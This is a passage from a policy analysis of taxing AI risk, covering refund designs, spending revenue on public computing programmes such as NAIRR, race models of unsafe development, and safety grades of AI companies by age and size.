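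A refund per token would spread the money according to use, but it would also reward long-winded answers. If the government paid $1 per million tokens and a small model could generate them for 40 cents, a developer could profit by producing text that nobody read. Limiting the refund to tokens that customers paid for would help, though two companies could still buy tokens from each other to collect it.

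The closest equivalent to useful energy may be audited safe use, such as the number of customer tasks completed by models that have passed an independent test. Junk text wouldn't count, and a dangerous model kept in-house would earn no refund, though its developer would still owe the tax. But the money would mostly go to companies with many ordinary customers. A could earn a large refund from homework help and use it to pay the tax on a far riskier project. B would also have to pay for the audits. Unlike a credit for particular safety work, the refund grows with the number of customers even if the developer does nothing more to protect them.

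Checking output takes work even in Sweden. The Swedish EPA's *Environmental charge for emissions of nitrogen oxides* describes yearly audits of emissions and energy, and an accredited laboratory checks each plant's meters at least once a year. An AI refund would need similar checks on output that is much easier to fake than heat.

Dividing the revenue equally among developers as a flat credit would avoid the need to measure output. But with only two developers, each would get back half of any extra tax it paid, so the government should set the credit in advance here too.

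### Tax cuts and payments to the public

The government could instead keep the revenue and cut other taxes. In Long and Soubeyran's example, a dollar of public revenue is worth $1.50 because it replaces taxes that do economic damage. At that value, using the $105 million from A and B this way would benefit society by an extra $52.5 million. Giving B a $4 million credit would reduce this gain by $2 million, a real cost even though the $4 million itself is only a transfer.

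Tax cuts would do little to help B enter. A lower corporate tax rate is worth nothing to a company until it makes a profit. If B had 30 employees who each earned $200,000, cutting its payroll tax by one percentage point would save it $60,000, compared with a compliance bill of $4 million. A would save more because it employs more people.

Equal cash payments to the public would not lower the cost of entry either, but they would give people some compensation for bearing the risk of a catastrophe before one could kill them. A refund to developers returns the money to the companies that create the risk, and Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner acknowledge that it breaks the principle that polluters should pay. Paying the public might also make the tax more popular, though probably not by much at first. A tax that raised $2 billion, the expected harm in Weil's example, would fund a payment of about $6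 to each American.

The government can combine these payments with flat credits, since neither changes the tax on the next unit of risk. With only A and B, the credits would cost $8 million of the $105 million in revenue, leaving $97 million for the public. With A and 40 entrants like B, they would cost $164 million of $300 million. Denying A the credit would save only $4 million and create a new notch at whatever size the credit stopped.

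## Spending the revenue on public computing power

After paying the flat credits, the government would have $136 million left from A and 40 entrants like B. It could spend this on public compute, which is computing power that a government pays for or arranges and allocates under public rules. Computing power is one of the largest costs of developing AI, and developers must pay for it before a model earns anything, so free computing power would be especially valuable to B, whose capital is expensive.

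The main American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and educators access to computing, data and AI models. Axios (2024) reported that NAIRR was meant to increase competition. So far it has mostly helped universities, and its budget is far too small to create a rival to A.

### How NAIRR works

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, leads NAIRR. Some of its computing power comes from publicly funded supercomputers, such as Lonestar at the University of Texas. Companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic donate chip time, cloud credits or access to their models. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* counts 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors.

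The University of Arizona's *NAIRR Pilot Meeting 2025* (2025) describes four focus areas. The most relevant here is NAIRR Open, which supports open research. The others cover research with sensitive data, software that works across different systems, and teaching.

Researchers ask for time on a particular system rather than for money. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a guide from a company that helps people apply for grants, describes a monthly cycle and a three-page request for a "Start-Up" allocation, which is the first allocation for a research project. Cornell University used one for KnotGym, a virtual environment that tests how well AI systems can tie and untie knots.

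Allocations are small by the standards of AI companies. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* reports that a project by David Baker, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on Lonestar. The cloud company Voltage Park promised the whole programme a million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to NSF. If the programme's roughly 900 teams shared those hours equally, each would get about 1,100, worth $2,200 at $2 an hour. Other donations and the public supercomputers provide additional computing time.

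### A $2.6 billion plan and a $30 million budget

In January 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on NAIRR over six years, or about $433 million a year. NSF launched a pilot in January 2024 without that money. Mugglehead, a business news site, reported at the time that the initiative would get $800 million a year for three years if Congress approved, but Congress never provided close to that much.

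The pilot still grew, and had served more than 400 research teams when NSF invited bids in 2025 for a centre to run a permanent version. On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it had won the award, worth $35 million over five years, and would run the centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The new centre's tasks include building a single portal, coordinating the organisations that supply computing, and training users (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*).

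The award comes to $7 million a year, while the task force wanted $55 million to $65 million a year for the organisation running NAIRR. The award pays mainly for coordination and support, so it won't add many chips.

NSF has not published a single total for NAIRR's current budget. The clearest figure is the $30 million that Congress provided for fiscal 2026, which ended in September, according to the official statement accompanying the law (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*). A reported addition of $400 million for the same year is probably a mistake, because the statement lists no such sum for NAIRR, and the office managing NAIRR had only $249 million for all its programmes in fiscal 2025, according to slides by NSF (2026).

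The $30 million understates what users receive, because NSF pays for supercomputers separately and companies donate resources. NSF also funds some related programmes separately, with about $100 million available for state and regional AI hubs and $83 million awarded for data systems. Counting all of this would overstate NAIRR's budget, since much of it also serves other purposes.

### Which companies could use it

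The CREATE AI Act, H.R. 2385, would establish NAIRR in law if NSF's director judged the pilot successful. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) gives its purposes as advancing AI research, training workers and expanding the country's research capacity, and doesn't mention competition.

Researchers, educators and students at universities, nonprofits, federal agencies and federally funded research centres could use NAIRR. A company would qualify only if it was a small business that had received money from a federal agency, or if NSF and the White House science office added a new category. B could therefore raise $500 million from investors and still be ineligible, while a small business with a $300,000 federal research grant could apply.

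Many small companies get their first federal money from the Small Business Innovation Research programme. Its legal authority lapsed in September 2025, and a bill to renew it was still pending in the House in April 2026, when NSF published its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress*. Companies with earlier awards would still qualify, but a long lapse would leave fewer ways for new companies to qualify.

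The bill is more lenient about investors, because it sets aside the federal rules that normally count a company's affiliates when deciding whether it is small. B could share a major investor with a much larger AI company without losing access, which avoids the problem that a broad aggregation rule creates. A subsidiary of A would probably still be ineligible, because the Small Business Act also requires a small business to be independently owned and operated.

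NSF could charge fees, but it would have to offer a free tier and keep research as NAIRR's primary purpose. Users could buy extra time at cost. B might then avoid paying a cloud company's profit margin, though a small public system could easily have higher costs than a large cloud provider.

The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) showed no further action by early September, and the bill will lapse in January if it has not become law. NYU Tandon's *NAIRR 'Essential' to maintain US leadership in AI, experts say* says that an earlier version also cleared the committee in 2024 but failed in that Congress. NSF has been able to set up the operations centre without the act, and the amended bill authorises no specific sum, so passing it would make NAIRR more secure but not necessarily larger.

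The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group representing many of the largest technology companies, among the bill's supporters. These companies have reasons to like NAIRR, which trains their future employees and buys their products. But they would be less likely to support it if they expected it to finance serious competitors.

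### Other public programmes

Some governments give start-ups easier access. The European Union's AI factories, which are supercomputing centres with support staff, offer start-ups and small businesses free time for AI development. Companies can apply for up to 50,000 chip-hours, worth $100,000 at $2 an hour, through one route and for more through another. Britain's AI Research Resource is open to small and medium-sized companies as well as universities.

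New York's Empire AI mainly serves researchers at its member universities. California's CalCompute, a public computing cluster, is still a plan. SB 53, the state's AI safety law, calls for a group of experts to design it, but only once the legislature funds the work.

| Programme | Size | Access for start-ups |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | $30 million in fiscal 2026, plus donations and shared supercomputers | Under the CREATE AI Act, small businesses that have received federal money |
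| CalCompute | No cluster yet; design due by January 2027 | Undecided |
| Empire AI | More than $500 million in public and private money, spread over several years | Little direct access |
| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 chips in its largest system, Isambard-AI; twentyfold expansion planned by 2030 | Small and medium-sized companies can apply |
| EU AI factories | 19 selected by late 2025 | Free time for start-ups and small businesses |
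| EU AI gigafactories | Up to five planned, with about 100,000 advanced chips each | Would depend on each site's terms |

Only the gigafactories are designed on the scale of a leading AI company. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, as assumed in earlier sections, 100,000 chips could do about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in a year. Isambard-AI could do about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> if it did nothing else. But the gigafactories are supposed to be partnerships with private companies, which will expect to earn money from them, so a start-up may have to pay close to the market price.

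### What a tax could buy

Technology companies are on course to spend about $700 billion on data centres in 2026, which is equivalent to spending NAIRR's annual appropriation every 23 minutes.

A single training run is a fairer comparison, because an entrant doesn't have to match the whole industry. By outside estimates, the largest runs of 2025 used around 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so 10<sup>27</sup> is probably a cautious figure for the largest runs now. A run of that size would take 694 million hours on the same chips and cost about $1.4 billion at $2 per chip-hour.

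| Source of money | Amount a year | Chip-hours | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR's 2026 appropriation | $30 million | 15 million | 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Tax on A and 40 entrants, after credits | $136 million | 68 million | 9.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| The task force's plan | $433 million | 217 million | 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Salinas's electricity tax | $1.76 billion | 880 million | 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

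Salinas wants to spend the revenue from her tax on other things, but the amount shows what a realistic AI tax could achieve. If the government divided the $1.76 billion among NAIRR's 900 teams, each would get about 980,000 chip-hours a year, nearly as many as Voltage Park promised the entire programme and enough to transform academic research. The same money would pay for one frontier training run a year at a single company, with about $370 million left over, or about 3 percent of a run for each of 40 entrants.

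A 1 percent tax on data centre spending would raise $7 billion if spending stayed at $700 billion, enough for five frontier training runs. The federal government has shown that it can fund AI on a similar scale. *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to using AI in scientific research, in an effort led by the Energy Department.

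### Could public compute create a rival?

A free frontier run would not by itself make B a lasting competitor. B would first need computing power for experiments, which can use more than the final run, and it would have to hire researchers whom A can pay very well. It would then need more chips as it gained customers, which would raise its costs. NAIRR couldn't cover those costs if research had to remain its primary purpose.

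The government would also have to give most of the money to a few companies. NSF knows how to judge hundreds of research proposals, but choosing one start-up to receive $1.4 billion of computing power is closer to what venture capitalists do. The losing companies would complain, and A would have a strong incentive to lobby for a programme that spread the money thinly.

The best counterargument is that a competitor may not need to match A's largest run. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took only 2.8 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is $5.6 million, so NAIRR's appropriation would pay for five such runs. But DeepSeek's figure left out its earlier research and experiments, and the company already had many chips and a strong research team.

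A project by the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, shows what a more concentrated grant might do. NSF is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to the project, which aims to develop fully open models for science. If the institute spent all $152 million on computing, it could do about 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, roughly a ninth of the frontier run above. This seems enough to produce useful specialised models that could be built on by companies that could never afford to train their own.

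Public compute is therefore more likely to produce good followers than a new leader. Followers can still limit what A charges for ordinary services, such as answering customers' questions, even if A keeps its lead in the most powerful models. But a grant programme of NAIRR's size would do almost nothing to stop one company from controlling the most powerful technology.

### Free computing and the price of risk

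Unlike a flat credit, free computing power can encourage B to create more risk. Suppose a unit of taxed activity needs $800,000 of computing power, brings in $1.4 million before that cost, and does $1 million of harm, so the tax on it is $1 million. If B has to buy the computing power, it would earn $600,000 before tax, which is less than the tax, so it doesn't go ahead. If the computing power is free and B can't use it for anything else, B goes ahead and gains $400,000. Society loses $400,000, because the activity brings in $1.4 million but uses $800,000 of publicly funded computing power and does $1 million of harm.

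A small grant avoids this problem. If B already plans five worthwhile units and gets $1.6 million of free computing, it uses the grant for two of them and buys computing for the other three. B would still pay full price for a sixth unit, so the grant works like a cash payment, except that B can't use it to pay the auditors. A large grant is riskier because B may run out of worthwhile projects before it uses all the free hours. NSF could reduce the waste by reviewing each project or letting B return unused hours for part of their value.

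The tax also has to count computing done on public machines. The short tax return suggested for small developers relies on bills from cloud providers, which would not include free hours on a university supercomputer. NAIRR's operators would also have to report B's use to the tax office. Otherwise the government would pay for the computing and exempt it from the tax.

### Help for safety research

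Most of NAIRR's projects raise none of these problems, because their goal isn't to build more powerful general models. One team is training a model to identify crop pests, and another is developing a system that plans radiation treatment for cervical cancer.

Some of the work directly concerns safety. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette found that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. A project at Northeastern University will let researchers study the internal computations of large language models. Doctoral students at the University of Utah are checking whether compressed models, which cost less to run, remain reliable.

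Research like this needs far less computing power than a frontier run, since it usually starts from an existing model. It can also help every developer at once. Suppose a $2 million study lowered the harm from each unit by 5 percent. A and 40 entrants carry out a total of 300 units, so the study would prevent $15 million of harm a year. A would save at most $5 million in tax, and only if the government lowered the rate to match the lower harm. The most a company would spend on the study is therefore less than its value to everyone, which is a good reason for public funding even if no new company ever enters the market.

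Academic access could also help entrants indirectly. B might hire people trained through NAIRR, and B can build on published research. But A benefits from both and can usually offer higher salaries, so academic access is weak protection against entrenchment.

### Buying from the incumbents

Much of the money would flow back to large technology companies. Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and also develop models or invest in companies that do.

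If the government spends all its tax revenue on computing from A, which makes a 30 percent profit on the sale, A gets back $300,000 in profit for every extra $1 million of tax it pays. The real price of another unit of risk therefore falls to $700,000. The Swedish refund has the same weakness, since a large firm gets back part of its own tax. The government could avoid this by fixing the computing budget in advance, as Fischer recommends for refunds, or by buying from companies that don't develop AI.

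Smaller cloud companies and university supercomputing centres would be better suppliers from this point of view, even if they buy their chips from Nvidia. Britain has also used Intel chips for one of its public AI systems. A programme funded by Salinas's tax would add only about 0.25 percent to data centre spending, so it probably wouldn't raise chip prices for other buyers.

Donations create a different kind of dependence. At the pilot's launch, Nvidia pledged $30 million worth of technology and Microsoft pledged $20 million of cloud credits. Together, these pledges exceed Congress's $30 million for fiscal 2026. A researcher who builds a project around one company's cloud may have to rewrite a lot of software to move elsewhere when the credits run out. Someone who relies on a company's free access might also hesitate to publish embarrassing findings about its models.

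Still, refusing donations would leave many researchers with nothing. NSF could ask donors to commit for several years and let researchers publish freely, and use public money for the most sensitive safety work. The CREATE AI Act would instead direct NSF to seek more donations, but would also require a review of donated and other resources for concerns such as ethics and security.

### Earmarked taxes and annual budgets

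A government could earmark the tax, reserving its revenue by law for public compute. An earmark shows taxpayers what they are paying for and might win support from universities and start-ups. But the tax would raise less money if it succeeded in reducing the taxed activity. If A and the 40 entrants halved that activity, revenue would fall from $300 million to $150 million. The flat credits would still cost $164 million, so nothing would be left for computing.

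Fast growth could hide this effect for a while. If activity would have tripled without the tax and the tax cut that total in half, revenue would still be 1.5 times what it was. Public compute would then depend on the industry continuing to create risk, and safety researchers would lose money every time a developer gave up a dangerous project. It would be better to put the tax revenue into the general budget and decide separately how much computing power the public needs.

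That approach leaves the programme open to cuts by lawmakers every year. For fiscal 2026, the White House wanted to reduce NSF's budget by 57 percent, but Congress cut it by only 3.4 percent, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026). NAIRR did relatively well. The House committee proposed $25 million for it, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025), and the final law gave it $30 million.

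The White House then asked for a cut of nearly 55 percent to NSF for fiscal 2027, and the House committee proposed a cut of 20 percent, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026). NSF's request would reduce its AI funding from $965 million in 2025 to $655 million, while still moving NAIRR beyond the pilot stage. NSF also began terminating existing grants in large numbers in April 2025, including some on detecting deepfakes, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*.

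An earmark offers only partial protection, because Congress can cut a programme's other funding to offset it. If a tax brought NAIRR $50 million a year and Congress then removed NAIRR's $30 million appropriation, the programme would gain only $20 million. Congress could also change the earmark.

Buying computers would protect the programme better than renting them, because a university could keep using them for research after Congress had lost interest. If a chip costs $40,000 including its share of the network and building, $136 million buys 3,400 chips. Over five years they could supply about 149 million chip-hours, while the same money would rent 68 million. The owner would also have to pay for electricity and staff, and the chips would be badly out of date by the end of the five years.

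## Why tax relief can draw in less careful developers

Exemptions, credits and free computing power all help new developers enter or grow, so they increase the amount of risky activity. The examples so far assume that each unit of this activity does $1 million of harm, whoever carries it out. If entrants are less careful than incumbents, relief could do much more damage than in those examples.

The effect on total harm also depends on the displacement ratio, *d*, which is how many units of incumbent activity disappear for each unit an entrant adds. If relief brings in *x* new units that do *h*<sub>E</sub> of harm each, and an incumbent's unit does *h*<sub>I</sub>, total harm changes by

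Δ*H* = *x* × (*h*<sub>E</sub> − *d* × *h*<sub>I</sub>).

For example, suppose entrants add 10 units that do $2 million of harm each. If the displacement ratio is 0.8, they displace 8 incumbent units that would have done $1 million of harm each. Entrants add $20 million of harm and incumbents do $8 million less, so total harm rises by $12 million.

Relief lowers harm only if *h*<sub>E</sub> is less than *d* × *h*<sub>I</sub>. At a ratio of 0.8, entrants would have to be more than 20 percent safer than incumbents. The change in harm from 10 new units, when an incumbent's unit does $1 million, would be:

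| Entrant's harm per unit | *d* = 0.2 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.8 | *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | +$3 million | $0 | −$3 million | −$5 million |
| $1 million | +$8 million | +$5 million | +$2 million | $0 |
| $2 million | +$18 million | +$15 million | +$12 million | +$10 million |

There seems to be no good estimate of the displacement ratio for AI. It would be close to 1 if entrants mostly took customers from A, and close to 0 if they mostly served people who would not otherwise use AI. It could be negative if A responded to a new rival by training more models.

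A flat credit doesn't solve this problem. It keeps the tax on B's next unit at $1 million, but that is only half the right rate if the unit does $2 million of harm. The extra harm might still be worth accepting if customers gained enough from the new services.

Competition can also change how carefully incumbents do the work they keep. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. If incumbents carried out *Q* units before the relief and the harm from each changes by *g*, the formula needs another term:

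Δ*H* = *x* × (*h*<sub>E</sub> − *d* × *h*<sub>I</sub>) + *g* × (*Q* − *d* × *x*).

Of the 100 incumbent units at the start, 92 remain after the 10 new ones arrive. If pressure makes each remaining incumbent unit 5 percent more harmful, total harm rises by $16.6 million instead of $12 million. If competition makes them 5 percent safer, it rises by $7.4 million. They would have to become about 13 percent safer to cancel out the $12 million increase.

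### Why entrants might take less care

A small developer has less to lose in a disaster. A company is judgment-proof if it is too poor to pay for the harm it might cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who would lose no more from a $100,000 liability than from a $30,000 one.

Suppose a precaution costs $3 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. It prevents $10 million of expected harm, so it is worthwhile. But a developer with assets of $200 million can lose only that much, so the precaution saves it only $2 million in expected damages. The developer would need at least $300 million in assets for the precaution to pay off. Shavell shows that under this kind of liability, companies with very few assets take no care, and beyond that point care increases with assets.

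The problem is smaller if a developer has to pay only when it was careless. The precaution then removes the developer's whole 2 percent chance of losing $200 million, an expected saving of $4 million, so the developer takes the precaution. But it pays nothing for the 1 percent risk that remains, so it may take on too many dangerous projects.

Incumbents can be judgment-proof too. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that no AI company could pay for a large enough catastrophe, and notes that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A precaution that lowered the chance of such a disaster by 1 in 10,000 would be worth $1.6 billion to society. A company with $1 trillion of assets would save only $100 million in expected damages, which gives it far too little reason to take care. A start-up with $100 million of assets would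 save only $10,000, so it has almost no reason to take care.

A tax on risk can help because a developer pays it before anything goes wrong. But a tax on computation is the same whether the developer is careful or not, so it discourages excessive computation without encouraging safety. An exemption removes even this restraint for the companies that liability restrains least. Compulsory insurance or a minimum level of assets might fill the gap, although Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can exclude companies that ought to be allowed to operate.

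Some safety work also costs about the same whatever the developer's size. If a security team costs $20 million a year and prevents $500,000 of harm per unit, A should hire it, because it would prevent $50 million of harm across A's 100 units, but only $2.5 million across B's five. B is right not to hire the team, even from society's point of view, but its units are then more dangerous than A's and should carry a higher tax.

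A large company also has more to lose from damage to its reputation. If a scandal drove away a tenth of its customers, a company with $10 billion of revenue would lose $1 billion a year, while one with $50 million could lose at most $50 million. But a start-up may have to prove that it is safe before cautious customers will buy from it.

Entrants also start behind, which may tempt them to take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people race each other. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. The unsafe choice brought a larger immediate payoff but increased the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying the race. Players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often, and so did players whose opponent had just chosen it.

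This is fairly weak evidence about AI companies. The 338 participants were not running companies, and their choices put only their own winnings at risk. The result about falling behind came from an exploratory analysis, done after the data did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses.

### What race models predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each of *n* teams chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That team's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

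Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, so a high *μ* means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity between the teams. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium follows in four steps:

1. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*.
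2. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *ε* × *s* × *e*/*μ*.
3. The team wins with probability 1/*n*, so the extra risk of disaster costs it *ε*/*n*.
4. The gain equals the cost when *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*e* × *n*), or zero if *μ* is at least *e* × *n*.

If *μ* and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams, 67 percent with three and 80 percent with five. A team in a crowded race is less likely to win, so it loses less by making its own project more dangerous.

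The result can reverse if each team knows its own capability but not the others'. With enmity at 0.5 and *μ* at 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56 to 72 percent, but with *μ* at 5 it lowers the chance from 3 to 1.3 percent. When *μ* is 5, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the team in second place. If *e* is 0.5 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. An entrant in third place would not change that chance, but one that came within 0.1 of the leader would raise it to 80 percent. In this version of the model, tax relief does no harm unless it narrows the leader's lead.

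All of this depends on the strong assumptions that there is one prize, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that every team draws its capability from the same range. But a subsidised start-up would usually be weaker than A, and real companies can share a market.

Later models make some of these assumptions more realistic. In Gan's model, arriving first improves a lab's odds of winning the prize without guaranteeing it. Gan calibrates the model by assuming a 75 percent chance of catastrophe with three racing labs. That chance falls to 53 percent with two labs and rises to 81 percent with four. This calculation assumes that adding labs doesn't by itself make the industry more dangerous. If each lab brings its own danger, labs may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates.

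The number of labs matters less if none of them can get ahead. Gan finds that if every lab published its discoveries immediately, all would slow to the pace they would choose if they decided together. In practice, labs would keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting the same resources among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed. But UChicago Harris (2026) reports that when there are few companies, giving them more resources can improve safety, because they can do more safety work while also developing faster. A compute grant might therefore do less harm if it went to an existing company than if it created a new one, which is a difficulty for a policy meant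 to help entrants. The researchers also find that a cautious public project could make the race safer.

Competition can even delay a release. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), two companies decide whether to release a new technology immediately or test it first. A large advantage from being first can make both release too early, especially if their technologies are similar. But if private testing reveals little, each may wait for the other to release first so it can learn from what happens. Similarly, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two equally advanced companies pause when they are only slightly beyond the safe level and race when they are far beyond it.

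### Why followers may add less risk

The case for relief is stronger if most of the danger comes from whoever reaches a new capability first. A commenter on Sammet and Wale's data tax made this argument, and doubts that charging a company $1 billion to train a model like ChatGPT would affect the risk of catastrophe once a much more powerful model existed. The commenter calls this an intuition and is open to changing it.

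If each of a follower's units does $200,000 of harm and the displacement ratio is 0.8, 10 new units reduce total harm by $6 million, assuming that each unit they displace from developer A would have done $1 million of harm. If A kept all its frontier work and lost only some homework help that did $100,000 of harm per unit, total harm would rise by $1.2 million.

The commenter suggests taxing models according to how close they are to the leading one. For example, a model with at least 30 percent as many parameters as the leader could pay a levy on the parameters above that line. If the leading model had 1 trillion parameters, a model with 200 billion would owe nothing, one with 500 billion would pay on 200 billion, and the leader would pay on 700 billion. This would spare small followers because they probably add less risk, which is a better reason than their size. Sammet and Wale acknowledge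 that their tax would give an advantage to incumbents, which could keep the models they had trained before it began. The commenter's version would reduce that advantage.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) extends the idea with a model in which the risk of disaster depends only on the leader's technology. A follower adds no risk directly, but it can still push the leader to keep developing. Suppose another month of progress carries a 2 percent chance of disaster. A monopolist would stop if that progress raised its future profits by 1 percent. With a rival close behind, the same progress might raise profits by 3 percent, because it would also protect the company's market share, so the company would continue.

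If each company can immediately see when the other stops, both stop once the danger outweighs even this larger gain. If they find out slowly enough, they may race until a disaster happens. A distant follower therefore seems much less dangerous than a close rival whose work is secret.

Fudenberg and Koh's model covers the danger of developing a technology but not of using it. If A refuses to help customers make weapons and B's slightly weaker model helps them, B adds a lot of risk even though it is a follower. The argument therefore applies better to accidents at the frontier than to misuse.

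### The dangers of protecting incumbents

Keeping entrants out has its own risks. If one company had a far more capable system than anyone else, it could gain enormous power over the economy and government. Choi and colleagues also warn that if hospitals or banks rely on only a few AI systems, one fault could disrupt them all at once. More developers would help if they built different systems, but not if most of them adapted the same underlying model.

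The harm formula omits all of this, and it should subtract any reduction in the danger from concentration. In the first example, relief would be worth its extra $12 million of harm if it lowered the chance of a $12 billion loss by more than 0.1 percentage points. Relief that created a capable alternative to A might do that, but small grants probably wouldn't.

A dominant company may also be too large to discipline. If the government's own services depended on A, a regulator would find it hard to threaten to shut down its models. Friedman proposes making AI companies jointly responsible for damage that one of them can't pay for, but suggests it might be better to keep the company that caused the damage in business if it were unusually well placed to prevent future harm. Expecting a rescue would give a company less reason to take care. It would be easier to let A fail if it had a strong competitor.

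Large companies can also shape the rules. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, expects giant AI providers to lobby for deregulation and set standards for everyone else. But the expert partly blames competition between these companies, so adding another giant might not help. Forty small developers would have less political influence than A, but inspecting them all would take much more work.

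Competition can also reward safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points to drug companies, which compete intensely but rarely cut corners on safety. Regulators require them to test new drugs before sale, courts can make them pay for harm, and doctors and patients prefer medicines with a good record. AI has few such safeguards, and customers find it hard to tell which models are safe.

Competition is therefore most likely to improve the kinds of safety that customers can see and care about. A bank choosing between A and B might reward the one that better protected its data. It would have little reason to pay more for a model less likely to help a stranger build a weapon. Independent tests could show customers which model was safer, but most of the benefit would still go to other people.

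### When several kinds of relief add up

An exemption and a compute grant are more dangerous together than either is alone. Suppose again that B's next unit needs $800,000 of computing power and does $1 million of harm, and that B has more free computing hours than it can use on better projects. The unit would cost B:

| Relief | Tax | Computing power | Total cost to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | $800,000 | $1.8 million |
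| Exemption | $0 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Compute grant | $1 million | $0 | $1 million |
| Both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With both kinds of relief, the government collects nothing for the harm and pays $800,000 towards the unit that causes it. B would go ahead even if the unit brought in only $100,000, and society would then lose $1.7 million. If B were less careful and the unit did $2 million of harm, the loss would be $2.7 million.

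A flat credit is safer to combine with a grant. B would still owe $1 million in tax on the unit, so it would turn down a project that brought in $100,000. A large grant could still pay for some harmful projects, just as it could with no other relief.

This kind of stacking could easily happen by accident, because the tax office would decide who was exempt and a science agency would hand out the computing power. A simple safeguard would be to end a developer's exemption when it accepted a large compute grant. B could then use the short tax return and a flat credit instead, while a university team with a few thousand free computing hours would stay exempt.

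## Evidence on developer size and safety practice

Tax relief for small developers lowers total harm only if their work is safer than the work it displaces, by a margin that depends on the displacement ratio. Nobody has measured any AI developer's harm per unit of work. The evidence consists of safety ratings, model tests, some well-documented company decisions, and records from industries where accidents are common enough to count. It gives some reason to worry about very new companies but little reason to trust large ones.

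### Safety grades for nine companies

The broadest rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition came out in July. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, ranging from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. It also sent every company a survey. Seven outside experts graded the companies, each weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

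| Company | Started | Base | Overall grade | Current harms | Safety framework | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | US | C+ (2.66) | B- | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2015 | US | C (2.28) | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | UK, part of Google | C (2.01) | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 2004 | US | D+ (1.32) | D- | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 2019 | China | D- (0.88) | C- | D- | Yes |
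| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | China | D- (0.87) | C- | D- | No |
| xAI | 2023 | US | F (0.65) | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | China | F (0.47) | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | 2023 | France | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

The three youngest companies got the three lowest scores, but Anthropic, the next youngest, scored highest. Across all nine, the correlation between the ranking by age and the ranking by score is about 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect match. With so few companies, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in seven.

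Size explains the grades even less. xAI has raised tens of billions of dollars but received a failing grade. Meta and Alibaba, among the world's largest technology companies, got a D+ and a D-. Between the previous edition and this one, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Age and size don't change fast enough to explain those shifts.

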